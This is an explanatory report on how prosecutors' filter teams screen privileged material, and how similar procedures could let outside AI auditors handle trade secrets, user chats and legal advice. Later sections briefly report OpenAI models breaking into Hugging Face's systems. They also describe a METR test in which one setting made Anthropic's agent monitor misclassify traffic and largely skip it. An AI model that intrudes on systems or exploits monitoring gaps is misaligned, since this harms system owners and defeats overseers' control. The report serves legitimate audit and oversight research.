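# Filter Teams as a Model for AI Auditors Who Handle Confidential Data

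## How a filter team keeps protected documents from investigators

A filter team is a group of lawyers and support staff who review seized documents before investigators do and withhold those the law protects. Federal prosecutors in the United States set one up when a search is likely to turn up messages between a suspect and a lawyer. The investigators and prosecutors building the case, known as the case team, see only what the filter team releases. Lawyers also call a filter team a "privilege team" or "taint team". According to WilmerHale's *Government "Taint Teams" May Open a Pandora's Box*, "taint" refers to an argument prosecutors want to prevent, that they tainted their investigation by reading records they had no right to see. Outside auditors of artificial intelligence companies face a related difficulty, because the records they need often contain trade secrets or private conversations.

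### Privilege and work product

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential exchanges with a lawyer from an opponent. *How to Fix DOJ Privilege Teams*, a 2023 law review comment by Dincher, gives four conditions. The communication must involve a client or prospective client. It must go to a lawyer, or a lawyer's subordinate, who is acting as a lawyer. It must be confidential and part of seeking legal advice. The client must also claim the privilege and not have waived it. Courts protect these exchanges because lawyers need to know the facts to advise well, and clients will hold back facts they expect a prosecutor to read. A company can also claim the privilege for what its employees tell its lawyers so that the company can get legal advice.

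The privilege protects communications with a lawyer but not the underlying facts, so prosecutors can still ask an employee about a payment she once described to a lawyer. According to *Legal Privilege*, a guide by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, messages to a company's in-house lawyer generally qualify only when the lawyer is giving legal rather than business advice. The privilege also does not apply when the client wanted the lawyer's help in committing a crime or fraud.

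Attorney work product is material that a lawyer prepares in anticipation of litigation, such as a memo on the weak points of a case or a list of questions for a witness. It can qualify even if the lawyer never sent it to anyone. A lawyer's selection of documents can also qualify if it reveals what the lawyer thinks is important and the other side has equal access to the larger set.

A law office holds plenty of both, and so does almost any company computer now. Levine (2018), in *The Seizure of Attorney-Client Communications*, points out that agents with a warrant now copy whole laptops and phones, so they also collect lawyers' messages from the in-boxes of employees who are not lawyers. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner says that agents who raid an office often take or copy all of its servers, and that internet providers routinely turn over the entire contents of an e-mail account. Lindita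 Ciko Torza and Timothy Coley, two government filter lawyers writing in the Department of Justice's *Combatting White-Collar Crime and Fraud* (2022), estimate that one gigabyte holds about 65,000 pages of Microsoft Word files. A free five-gigabyte iCloud account could therefore hold about 325,000 pages.

A prosecutor who has read a privileged message cannot unlearn it. Even inadvertent exposure can lead to disqualified prosecutors, mistrials or dismissed indictments, according to *The Role Government Filter Teams Play in Criminal Investigations* (Fox, Schrantz and colleagues, 2022). The paper adds that the material may spread among federal and state prosecutors before the person it belongs to finds out.

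### One e-mail on its way through the filter

In an invented case, agents suspect that a medical-device company reports sales it has not made. They get a warrant and copy the laptop of its finance manager, Okafor. The laptop holds tens of thousands of e-mails, including one that Okafor sent to the company's in-house lawyer, Lindqvist, and copied to the head of sales. The first paragraph asks Lindqvist whether the company may lawfully count a batch of pumps as sold while the hospital can still return them. The second tells the head of sales to ship 400 more pumps by Friday so that they count in the current quarter. The first paragraph is a request for legal advice, but the second is ordinary business and the kind of evidence the agents are looking for.

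The filter team is chosen before the search. The Justice Manual is the Department of Justice's handbook for federal prosecutors, and its chapter *Obtaining Evidence* calls for a filter team of "agents and lawyers not involved in the underlying investigation". The Department wrote that rule for searches of lawyers' premises, but prosecutors follow the same pattern more widely. In the example, nobody who works on the sales case may read Okafor's unfiltered mail. The filter lawyers are available to advise the agents during the search but don't take part in it.

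The filter team then gets written instructions, which prosecutors discuss with it before the search. Before anyone approves the warrant, the manual also requires prosecutors to decide whether a filter team, a judge, or a special master (a neutral person the court appoints) will do the review, and whether a judge or special master will see every document or only those a filter team finds arguably privileged. They must also decide whether the person searched gets copies and how the office will store and search the electronic files. The manual leaves these choices to the prosecutors.

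The Special Matters Unit, a standing filter team that the Justice Department created for its fraud prosecutors, has a template that answers these questions. Ciko Torza and Coley described it in the Department of Justice journal while they worked in the unit. Prosecutors add the template to the warrant application, so the judge who issues the warrant also sees the filter procedure. The two lawyers caution that no uniform national standard exists and that procedures should vary from district to district, so Okafor's e-mail might go through a somewhat different procedure in another court.

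Software does the first sorting, using a list of names and generic words that suggest a lawyer's involvement. The filter team compiles the list in consultation with the agents who carry out the search. For Okafor's laptop, the list would include Lindqvist's name and address, the company's outside law firms, and words like "attorney" and "legal advice". Mail with none of these terms can go to the case team based on the word search alone, with no judge involved. Okafor's e-mail has Lindqvist's address at the top, so the software sets it aside.

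The filter can miss privileged documents if that list contains only lawyers' names and addresses. In *United States v. Jimenez*, a federal case from 2017, a prosecutor from outside the case marked 62 e-mails as potentially privileged and had them delivered to the judge. Defence counsel named others that he considered privileged, which were notes Jimenez had e-mailed to himself about topics to raise with his attorneys. A list of lawyers' names and addresses would miss a message like that. If Okafor had typed her question about the pumps into a note to herself before writing to Lindqvist, the note might well have gone to the case team without the filter team reading it.

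A filter lawyer then reads the e-mails that the software set aside. Many are there by accident, such as a lunch invitation from Lindqvist or a newsletter with the word "attorney" in the footer, and the lawyer sends those to the case team. Okafor's e-mail takes more thought, because the lawyer has to decide whether she wanted legal advice or a business opinion. Hogan Lovells' *The Department of Justice introduces a new privilege team* (2020) argues that outsiders are badly placed to make such judgments, because a document can contain privileged information that only someone who knows the company would recognise. Some documents also mix legal and business purposes so closely that nobody can separate them. Most courts then look for the primary purpose, though Dincher notes that judges apply even that test inconsistently, and that the Supreme Court took up a case on the question but dismissed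 it without deciding. Okafor's e-mail is easier than these mixed documents because its two paragraphs can be cleanly separated.

After reading the documents, the filter lawyer sorts them into those to release, those to withhold and those in dispute. The template gives the lawyer three options for any potentially privileged document. The lawyer can ask the court to decide without the other side present, keep the document from the case team without settling whether it is privileged, or show it to the privilege holder and invite a claim. The second option is enough for the many documents the case team will never need. But the shipping instruction bears directly on the suspected fraud, so the filter lawyer shows this e-mail to the company.

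The company holds the privilege, not Okafor, because she was asking on its behalf. Under the protocols that the Special Matters Unit asks courts to approve, the filter team sends the privilege holder written notice and a deadline for objecting. The holder must object with a privilege log, which lists each document and the protection claimed for it. A blanket claim over a whole mailbox does not count. The entry for Okafor's e-mail might give the date, the three names and the words "request for legal advice on accounting for returnable goods", so that a judge can see why the company objects without learning what Okafor asked. If the company misses the deadline, the filter team asks the court to find that the company has given up its claim. In the example, the company objects in time and claims privilege over the whole e-mail. The filter lawyer accepts the claim for the first paragraph but disputes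 it for the second, and the two sides meet but do not resolve the dispute.

So the filter team asks for a court ruling, and each side files its arguments on a fixed timetable. The judge reads the e-mail in private and orders the company's question blacked out and the shipping instruction released. If the filter team had believed that Okafor wanted Lindqvist's help in faking sales, it could have asked the judge to lift the privilege from the first paragraph as well. The filter team handles these disputes because the case team cannot argue about a document it is not allowed to see.

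The last step is to release documents to the case team. Under the manual, the filter team tells the case team nothing until the filter team's lead lawyer gives the instruction. The lead lawyer sends the e-mail with its first paragraph blacked out, perhaps in an early batch if the case team has asked for the most important documents first. If a protected page still reaches the case team, the unit's protocols require whoever notices it to stop reading and return it.

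By this point at least one government attorney, the judge, and whoever prepared the company's log have read the question that Okafor put to her lawyer. A filter team limits who reads protected material, but some people still read it. Defence lawyers have objected to this, arguing that no government attorney should see their clients' privileged papers, even one kept separate from the investigation. Courts have mostly allowed the practice, with exceptions such as the opinion of Judge King (2019) for a federal appeals court, which found a filter team improper after a search of a Baltimore law firm. The separation keeps a secret from the people who could use it against its owner, but it helps much less if the owner objects to any stranger reading it.

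### From borrowed prosecutors to a standing unit

Filter teams were in use before any official rule for them existed. Dincher cites as an example a case that began in March 1992, when agents searched a law firm in White Plains, New York. The firm and its corporate client went to court to get their property back, and Judge Brieant (1994) took up the dispute in *In re Search Warrant for Law Offices Executed on March 19, 1992*. The rule came in 1995, when Deputy Attorney General Jamie Gorelick issued a memo that added a subsection on searches of attorneys to the prosecutors' handbook, then called the United States Attorneys' Manual.

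That policy is now section 9-13.420 of the Justice Manual, last updated in January 2025. It covers searches of lawyers who are under investigation, people who work for them, and in-house legal advisers. "Premises" in the policy includes phones, e-mail and cloud accounts. Prosecutors must first consider less intrusive routes, get approval from a United States Attorney or an Assistant Attorney General, and consult the Department of Justice's Criminal Division. The Department's *Clarification to JM 9-13.420* (2020), a memo from the end of that year, added that the Deputy Attorney General's office must be told of the proposed search and have a chance to comment, except in emergencies. It also refers to separate guidance on filter protocols from July 2020, which the current manual directs prosecutors to consult before any search of this kind.

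All of this is internal guidance, and the section states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. By its own terms, it also would not govern the search of Okafor's laptop, since she is not a lawyer and does not work for one, although filter teams are now common in cases like hers. Dincher, working from the 2021 text, complained that the manual lists the decisions a prosecutor must consider without saying how to decide them, so practice differs between offices and even between cases. That complaint still applies, because the current text requires "adequate precautions" in every case but leaves the procedures to depend on the facts, the district and the preferences of its judges.

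For most of this history, filter teams were made up of prosecutors borrowed from other cases for the length of the review. The Justice Department's Fraud Section moved away from that practice in mid-2018, when it set up a Privilege Review Team, and formally created the Special Matters Unit in 2020. The department's December 2020 staff list, *Fraud Section (FRD)*, shows that the unit had its own chief. The unit's lawyers conduct filter reviews, argue privilege disputes in court and train other prosecutors, but they do not investigate cases.

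The Department's reasons for this are less clear than the literature suggests. Dincher describes the unit as a response to the 2019 ruling on the Baltimore search. *Special Matters* (Frohock, 2021) connects it to *United States v. Esformes*, a Florida prosecution in which the filter team fell short, and to other criticism. But the Privilege Review Team predates both the Baltimore ruling and the November 2018 decision that faulted the prosecutors in *Esformes*, so the rulings may have hastened a change already under way.

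Members of a standing filter unit gain experience that borrowed prosecutors never had time to acquire, and they do not return to building cases in the same office. However, they still work for the department that is prosecuting, and the Special Matters Unit served only the Fraud Section and one task force. In August 2026, the Fraud Section became the White Collar and Corporate Enforcement Section, according to US Law Week's *DOJ Renames Fraud Section Following White House Driven Shakeup* (2026). The leadership list on the Department of Justice's *White Collar and Corporate Enforcement Section* page now includes a Filter and Special Projects Unit but no Special Matters Unit. It is unclear whether this is the old unit under another name.

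### When each side screens its own files

Civil lawsuits normally work without a filter team. Each side's lawyers remove the privileged documents from their own client's files, list them on a log, and give the rest to the opponent. A subpoena in a criminal investigation works in much the same way. Department of Justice filter lawyers suggest using one instead of a search warrant because the recipient can check for privilege before handing anything over. Prosecutors prefer a warrant when they fear that the warning a subpoena gives would allow someone to destroy evidence. But a warrant leaves the government holding unscreened documents, so it then needs a filter team.

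A civil litigant has to trust the opponent not to withhold too much as privileged, while a company whose servers the government holds has to trust the filter team not to pass too much to investigators. An auditor who sees only the files a company has selected is in the litigant's position, but has no judge to complain to unless a law or contract provides one.

In an AI audit, outsiders examine an AI company's models, data or practices against a stated question or standard and report findings that others can rely on. Auditors can answer some questions by using the product as any customer would. For others they need the developer's own records, often its training data, user logs or internal documents. Training data is the text, images, code and other material from which a model learned. Auditors might search it for pirated books or for questions from a test that the model later passed. User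 logs are stored conversations between people and the model. They could reveal how often the model gives dangerous advice, but they also contain whatever people confided to it. Internal documents include test results, incident reports, emails and minutes of the meetings at which managers decided to release a model. They most resemble what the agents copied from Okafor's laptop, and some will contain advice from the developer's lawyers.

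## Classify the material by what protects it

Privilege protected Okafor's e-mail, and only her employer could claim it. But different laws and contracts protect different records in an AI developer's files, and the rights often belong to people outside the company. Before anyone opens a file, the developer and the auditors need to work out what protects each kind of record, who holds that right and whom a leak would hurt.

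Suppose a company's chatbot advises a man in France to take a dangerous dose of heart medicine, and the company agrees to let an outside audit team investigate. The company has a record of the conversation, in which the man also mentions his wife's depression. It also has an engineer's timeline of the failure, the recipe for the mix of medical texts in the training data, and a memo in which its American lawyer estimates the chance of losing a lawsuit. The company can show the auditors the recipe under a suitable contract. It may have no right to show them the conversation. It can show them the memo, but might then have to give it to the man's lawyers as well.

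*AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), draws part of this distinction. It separates the risk to developers, whose trade secrets and safeguards an outsider might expose, from the privacy risk to the people the data describe. A contract between developer and auditor can deal with most of the first risk, but the people the data describe are not parties to it.

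### Trade secrets

Almost any technical record can be a trade secret under United States law. The definition in the U.S. Code's *18 U.S.C. § 1839* (2021) covers "all forms and types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information", on two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. An archived U.S. Department of Justice manual page for federal prosecutors, *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, calls this definition "very broad".

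The training recipe easily fits the definition of a trade secret, since a rival that knew the sources and their proportions could skip many expensive experiments. The engineer's timeline is harder to classify. Some lines may describe how the safety filter works, which a rival could copy. Others may record only that a warning went unread for three days. Disclosing that would embarrass the company and perhaps drive away customers, but it is a much weaker candidate for a trade secret than a working method. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from a federal appeals court, also ties secrecy to what another person could gain from the information. A reviewer can ask what someone could gain from each passage instead of accepting a "confidential" stamp on the whole document. Companies have reason to claim too much, and a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists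 trade secrecy claims among the difficulties of enforcing the EU's AI Act.

The owner does not have to hide the secret from everybody. Engineers need to know the recipe to use it, and the statute requires only reasonable measures to protect it. A confidentiality agreement is one of the most common. Under the same section, someone who accepted a duty of secrecy commits misappropriation by disclosing the information without consent. The Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that owners lose their right if they disclose a secret to people who have no obligation to protect it. So showing the recipe to auditors who have signed a confidentiality agreement does not by itself end its protection.

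Even with signed confidentiality agreements, a court could doubt a company's measures to protect its recipe if the company e-mailed it to forty auditors and never checked who kept copies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest showing some information only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. They note that companies already share sensitive information on controlled terms with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they pay to attack their systems. AI developers that give outsiders such access usually do it through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public.

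Two kinds of record look like ordinary trade secrets but need separate treatment. One is a secret that belongs to someone other than the developer, such as source code a business customer pasted into the chatbot. The developer cannot waive the customer's rights, and its contract with the customer may forbid it from showing the code to anyone. The other is information that would help people misuse the model, such as a prompt that reliably defeats its safeguards. The developer owns that secret, but a leak would mostly hurt other people, and damages paid to the developer would not help them.

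### Users' conversations

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. It treats showing a record to an auditor as a separate use of the data, for which the developer needs a lawful basis. The regulation lists six, including the person's consent, a legal obligation, a task in the public interest, and "legitimate interests" that the person's own rights do not override. A developer that volunteers for an audit is under no legal obligation, so it would probably rely on legitimate interests. It would have to show that the auditors need the conversations and that this need outweighs the users' interest in privacy.

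Even that is not enough for the man's conversation, because health data need an additional ground from a separate list. The list includes explicit consent and certain kinds of research and public interest, but not legitimate interests. The company could ask the man for his consent, but he cannot consent for his wife, whose depression is also in the conversation. The problem is worse in a large audit, because a sample of 50,000 conversations will contain health details about many people who have never used the product.

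The GDPR also requires data minimisation, which means using only the personal data necessary for the purpose. If the auditors want to know how often the chatbot recommends dangerous doses, they need the exchanges about medicines, perhaps with the age and weight the user gave, but not account names or the rest of each user's history. According to NTIA, researchers usually have routines for this already, such as collecting less data and obscuring sensitive details before storing anything.

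A common precaution is to pseudonymise the data by replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. The conversations remain personal data for the developer, which holds the key. Whether they are personal data for the auditors depends on whether the auditors have reasonable means of identifying anyone. The EU's Court of Justice considered this question in *EDPS v SRB* (2025), after an EU banking agency sent the accounting firm Deloitte coded comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors. The court held that coded data are not always personal data for every recipient, because some recipients have no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But it also held that the agency's duty to tell people who would receive their comments applied when the comments were collected, and depended on whether the data were personal for the agency, not for Deloitte. A developer therefore still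 has that duty even if it codes the data later.

Chat logs are also much harder to anonymize than a spreadsheet. The man may have typed his employer, his street and the name of his cardiologist into the conversation, and deleting his account name doesn't remove those details. An auditor who can identify him from the text holds personal data, even if the file is labeled anonymous.

The developer has usually also made its own promises to users, in its terms of service and privacy notice, about who may read their conversations and why. A notice that mentions only staff and service providers may not cover an independent auditor who reports to the public. The United States has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that breaks such a promise for deceiving its customers. A developer can add auditors to the notice for future conversations,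 but it collected the earlier ones under the old promise.

Some business customers have a stronger promise, a zero-retention contract, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after the model responds. This leaves a filter team with no logs to filter. If hospitals and banks are the customers most likely to insist on these contracts, stored logs will under-represent the uses where a wrong answer matters a great deal. The auditors can report this gap, but they can't fill it by asking the developer to start recording unless the customers agree.

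### Lawyers' advice and the risk of waiver

A company normally waives attorney-client privilege, and so loses the right to withhold a communication, by voluntarily showing it to an outsider, even one who promises to keep it confidential. The law firm note *The D.C. Circuit Gets It Right in Deloitte* (Faegre Drinker, 2010) points out that outsiders include the company's own accountants. Work-product protection is harder to waive because it exists to stop opponents from using a lawyer's preparation, and showing the material to a neutral outsider does not necessarily help an opponent.

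The main decision on independent auditors is the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Deloitte LLP* (2010). Dow Chemical was disputing the taxes of two partnerships with the Internal Revenue Service. Deloitte, Dow's auditor, insisted on seeing Dow's legal analysis before it would give Dow's accounts a clean opinion. Dow handed over a memorandum by an accountant and an in-house lawyer, and a tax opinion from its outside lawyers. The government later demanded both documents from Deloitte, along with Deloitte's own draft memo about a meeting with Dow's lawyers.

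The government conceded that Dow's two documents were work product, and the court rejected its argument that Dow had waived the protection. Under the court's test, a company waives work-product protection if it discloses the material to an adversary or to a conduit, meaning someone likely to pass it to an adversary. Deloitte was not Dow's adversary in the tax dispute that the documents concerned. It was not a conduit either, because the accountants' professional code forbade it to disclose client information without consent. The code made an exception for enforceable subpoenas, but Deloitte could refuse to comply and leave Dow to contest the subpoena in court, as it did. The court also held that an auditor's document can contain the client's work product, and it sent the draft memo back for the trial judge to read and decide how much of it qualified.

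An AI developer could use the same argument to protect its lawyer's memo, but its position would be weaker. AI auditors have no long-established professional code like the accountants', so the promise of secrecy has to come from a contract. That contract must be firm, because in earlier cases the D.C. Circuit had rejected a promise of confidentiality "to the extent possible" and a bare promise to give notice before releasing documents. A suitable contract would forbid disclosure and require the auditor to let the developer fight any subpoena. The court was also satisfied that a financial auditor can give its opinion without revealing everything it read, but an AI auditor that publishes detailed findings, or has agreed to report dangers to a regulator, looks more like a conduit.

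A government auditor is riskier still. The D.C. Circuit contrasted Dow with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had shown its expense reports to the Defense Department's audit agency. Another appeals court had held that this waived protection, because the department was the most likely opponent in any dispute over the expenses. A developer that shows its lawyer's memo to a government testing institute could face the same argument if another part of that government might sue it.

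The memo might also not qualify as work product at all. Most federal appeals courts ask whether someone wrote the document because of expected litigation, while the Fifth Circuit asks whether litigation was the primary purpose. Applying the more common test, the First Circuit decided in *Textron* (2009) that a company's tax workpapers did not qualify, because the company had prepared them to support its accounts. A memo that the developer's lawyers write after every serious incident, whether or not anyone threatens to sue, could fail for a similar reason. But the engineer's timeline may be work product, even though no lawyer wrote it, if the lawyer requested it for the expected lawsuit.

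Courts have continued to separate the two protections since *Deloitte*. In *United States v. Sanmina* (2020), a company gave memos by its in-house lawyers to an outside firm that was valuing some stock, and then gave the firm's report to the tax authorities. The Ninth Circuit held that giving the firm the memos for a valuation waived attorney-client privilege but not work-product protection. The company still had to release the factual parts of the memos because it later relied on the report against the tax authorities. A developer that defends itself in court with an audit report should expect a similar demand for any memo the auditor relied on in the report.

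When agents seize a laptop, the owner has not chosen to disclose anything, so a government filter lawyer can read privileged email without the owner waiving the privilege. In a voluntary audit, the developer chooses to hand over its files, and the filter team is itself an outsider. Letting that team read the lawyer's advice may waive the privilege even before the audit team sees it. In a lawsuit, a federal judge can order that disclosures in the case waive nothing, but a voluntary audit has no judge to do so. It is safer for the developer's own lawyers to remove and list the privileged documents first, though this gives the developer a chance to hide things, which an independent filter team is supposed to prevent. The auditors can limit what they miss by asking for the facts, which the privilege does not cover, through the timeline and interviews with the engineers.

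### What European law lets outsiders see

The contracts above depend on the developer's consent, but the EU's AI Act does not. The current text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 91 lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to supply any information it needs to check compliance, and Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 75a lets the Commission's AI Office appoint outside experts and auditors to help monitor the AI systems it supervises directly.

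The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 2026, lets the Commission demand a company's source code, its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and every level of access its own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The rules don't name users' conversations among the material a company must hand over, so an evaluator who wanted them would still have to satisfy the GDPR.

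In return, Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. The article has applied since August 2025, according to Noerr's *Another milestone towards the full applicability of the AI Act* (2025). Authorities may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission must consider an expert's security arrangements before appointing them, and can dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information.

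The implementing regulation also includes a procedure similar to a filter team. When the Commission moves towards fining a developer, the developer may see the evidence, some of which may be other companies' secrets. The developer's own staff get redacted copies, while a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts normally get everything, on condition that they do not share it with the developer. Whoever supplied a document may have to justify each claim of secrecy, provide a redacted version and describe the missing material without revealing it. If they don't, the Commission may treat the document as not confidential.

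Private auditors get less from European law. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice must have independent outsiders assess their models for the most serious risks, unless a model has already been shown to be comparably safe or they cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, summarises the terms, under which evaluators get adequate access, for example to the model's internal activations, and must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols.

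The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, goes further on user data. It gives "vetted researchers" a right to request data from the largest platforms and search engines to study risks to society. ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot in that group on August 31, 2026, and its obligations begin in January 2027. But the Commission classed it as a search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that most people's ordinary use of it does not necessarily involve a web search. It is unclear whether researchers will get access to conversations that don't involve one.

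Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), researchers apply to a national regulator for access to data. They must belong to a research organisation, declare that they are independent of commercial interests in the project, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results free of charge. Many commercial audit firms would not qualify, though the DSA separately requires the companies that hold the data to pay for a yearly independent audit and give those auditors access to relevant data. The regulator normally decides within 80 working days whether to send the company a formal request. It also decides how the researchers will get the data, and can require a secure processing environment, where they analyse the data without receiving a copy and the operator logs each person's access.

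The European Commission treats trade secrets and other commercial considerations as a reason to change the means of access, for instance by adding security conditions, rather than as an automatic ground for refusing such a request. A formal request from the regulator also gives the company a lawful basis under the GDPR, which a voluntary audit leaves open, because the company is then legally obliged to provide the data. The researchers still need a lawful basis of their own, and an additional ground if the data concern health.

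The table sorts four records from the invented incident and two others that auditors might meet in the same company.

| Record | What protects it | Who holds the right | Harm if it leaks | What an audit team could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe for the training mix | Trade secret law | Developer | Rivals copy costly research | The recipe itself, on site and under a confidentiality agreement |
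| The man's medical chat | GDPR, with extra rules for health data; the privacy notice | The man, and his wife for what concerns her | Exposure of two people's illnesses | Only the exchange about the dose, without identifying details, once there is a lawful basis |
| Lawyer's memo on the incident | Attorney-client privilege; work product if written because of an expected lawsuit | Developer | The man's lawyers learn the defence strategy | An entry on a list of withheld documents |
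| Engineer's timeline of the incident | Trade secret law for technical passages; possibly work product if a lawyer requested it for the lawsuit | Developer | Embarrassment, and some help to rivals | Most of it, with technical passages viewed on site, unless it is work product |
| Source code a business customer pasted into the chatbot | Trade secret law and the customer's contract | Customer | The customer's rivals or attackers can use it | Nothing without the customer's permission; under zero retention, no stored copy exists |
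| Prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards | Trade secret law, probably | Developer | Strangers misuse the model and hurt other people | The prompt, for a few named testers on a secure machine |

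## Check that filtering will not remove the evidence

A filter team suits an audit only if the auditors can answer their question without the protected records. Prosecutors rarely have to worry about this. When the judge blacked out Okafor's question to her company's lawyer, the case team lost a paragraph it had no right to use but kept the instruction to ship 400 pumps. That paragraph might have helped the prosecution, but the law already required prosecutors to prove their case without it.

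An audit team may have no evidence left after the same filtering. In the invented case of the chatbot and the heart medicine, the man's conversation is full of protected health data, but it is also the best evidence of what the chatbot told him to take. If a filter team withholds the conversation to protect his privacy, the auditors can no longer investigate his case.

Courts can protect a trade secret by restricting how people read a document instead of removing it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes patent lawsuits in which one side inspects the other's source code on a secured computer at a lawyer's office. The inspectors take no copies, and a log records every inspection. If even that would expose too much, auditors can ask for a derived answer. Someone allowed to read the protected record, or a program that runs on it, gives them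 only a count, a label, or a yes or no.

Nobody appears to have proposed filter teams for AI audits by name. This report bases the comparison on court practice and on papers about AI auditing, which borrow from company mergers, banking and nuclear inspection instead.

### Was pirated or personal data used in training?

The copyright lawsuits against OpenAI show what evidence a privilege filter removes and what it leaves. In *Opinion & Order*, Judge Stein (2026) recounts that an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books in 2018 from Library Genesis, a website that the plaintiffs call a "notorious shadow library". OpenAI made two datasets from the books, trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on both, and deleted the datasets in mid-2022. The plaintiffs wanted to read OpenAI's correspondence with its lawyers about the deletion. A magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI had waived its privilege, partly because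 its lawyers had told the plaintiffs that it deleted the datasets "due to non-use". Stein overturned that ruling because the statement revealed no legal advice.

The plaintiffs therefore don't need to see OpenAI's lawyers' advice to show what the company downloaded, trained on and deleted. The advice might have helped them prove that the company infringed willfully, which can raise damages to $150,000 per work, but they were never entitled to see it.

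A filter for trade secrets would have done much more damage. Developers usually keep their training data confidential, so the filter might have removed the two datasets, which are the evidence. For this question, removal works for the lawyers' e-mails but not for the data. The auditors instead need an answer derived from the data, such as how many titles from a list of 10,000 known pirated books it contains, or whether it contains one person's medical record.

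In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run classifiers over the training data. A classifier labels each item by following written instructions, so investigators could count how often similar misbehavior occurred during training without reading everything.

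A "yes" from such a search is more informative than a "no". *Auditor in a box*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that checking one data pipeline does not rule out the same practice in one the auditors never saw. The data may also be gone. A search of OpenAI's current datasets in 2023 might have found no pirated books, although GPT-3 had learned from them. OpenAI later recovered versions of both datasets and gave them to the plaintiffs, who say these versions are incomplete.

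### Do the logs show a known harm going unreported?

To answer this, auditors need the conversations in which the harm occurred, the internal messages that show when staff learned of it, and whatever the company reported to regulators or the public. They do not need the lawyer's memo on the heart-medicine incident, since they have the engineer's timeline. But if a filter team also removes the conversations, the auditors cannot check that timeline.

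Blacking out parts of a conversation preserves more of the evidence, but blacking out the state of the man's kidneys could hide why the dose was dangerous. A doctor on the filter team could read the full conversation and pass on a label, such as "dangerous dose, flagged by staff on March 3". The auditors could then compare the labels with the company's reports and count the undisclosed cases.

It matters a lot who picks the conversations. In one of the copyright cases, *The New York Times* and other news publishers asked for a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI (2025) objected that, by the publishers' own admission, more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the publishers' claims. That leaves fewer than 2,000 relevant conversations. OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers.

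According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, the court rejected OpenAI's proposal, and Stein upheld an order for the whole sample. He found that the limit on the sample's size, the removal of identifying details and the court's protective order had adequately protected users. For an auditor, the problem with the proposal is that a search finds only text that matches its terms. If ChatGPT had reproduced an article without naming the newspaper, a search for the newspaper's name would miss it.

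Auditors looking for an unreported harm would also need conversations from before the company fixed the problem. In March 2026, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs came from before OpenAI added a filter that blocks the model from repeating protected books and articles.

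### Did a release follow the company's safety policy?

Removal works best for this question, because most of the evidence shows who did what and when. The policy might require a test for help with cyberattacks, set a maximum score and name the executive who must approve the release. A filter team can black out the attack instructions used in the test and any legal advice in the minutes, and the auditors can still see the test date, the score and the executive's signature.

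A broad privilege claim could still hide the decision. If a company lawyer attended the release meeting, the developer might claim privilege over all of the minutes. The filter team would then have to separate the legal advice from the business decision, as the filter lawyer did with Okafor's e-mail.

Removing confidential material can also remove the evidence when the fault lies in a technical detail. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing one software setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' traffic, which made Anthropic much less likely to monitor it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. A filter team told to remove trade secrets might well have blacked out the setting. A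 derived answer would not have helped either, because the answer to "Does the company monitor its agents?" would have been yes.

METR found the flaw through an embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues suggest screening material before it leaves the building, as research centers do with sensitive health data. The auditors read the material before it is screened, so they can follow a lead that nobody anticipated. But they will also come across secrets by accident, for instance by overhearing a conversation. Screening also does little to protect records that the auditors should never have read, such as a lawyer's memo that loses its privilege when an outsider sees it.

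### What filtering does to a random sample

Auditors who cannot read a million records usually read a random sample, and filtering can make that sample misleading. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 stored conversations violate the company's policy and the auditors read 30,000 chosen at random. Each violating conversation has a 97% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the auditors miss all 100 is 0.97^100, or about 5%.

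Now suppose that a filter team first withholds conversations with health details, and that these contain 60 of the 100 violations. Only 40 remain, and the chance of missing them all is 0.97 to the 40th power, or about 30%. On average, the auditors would find about one violation instead of three, and they could not tell why from their sample.

They could bring the risk back down to 5% by reading about 73,000 conversations. But a larger sample would not correct their estimate of how common violations are. Even if they read every released conversation, they would find only 40 violations and underestimate the problem by more than half.

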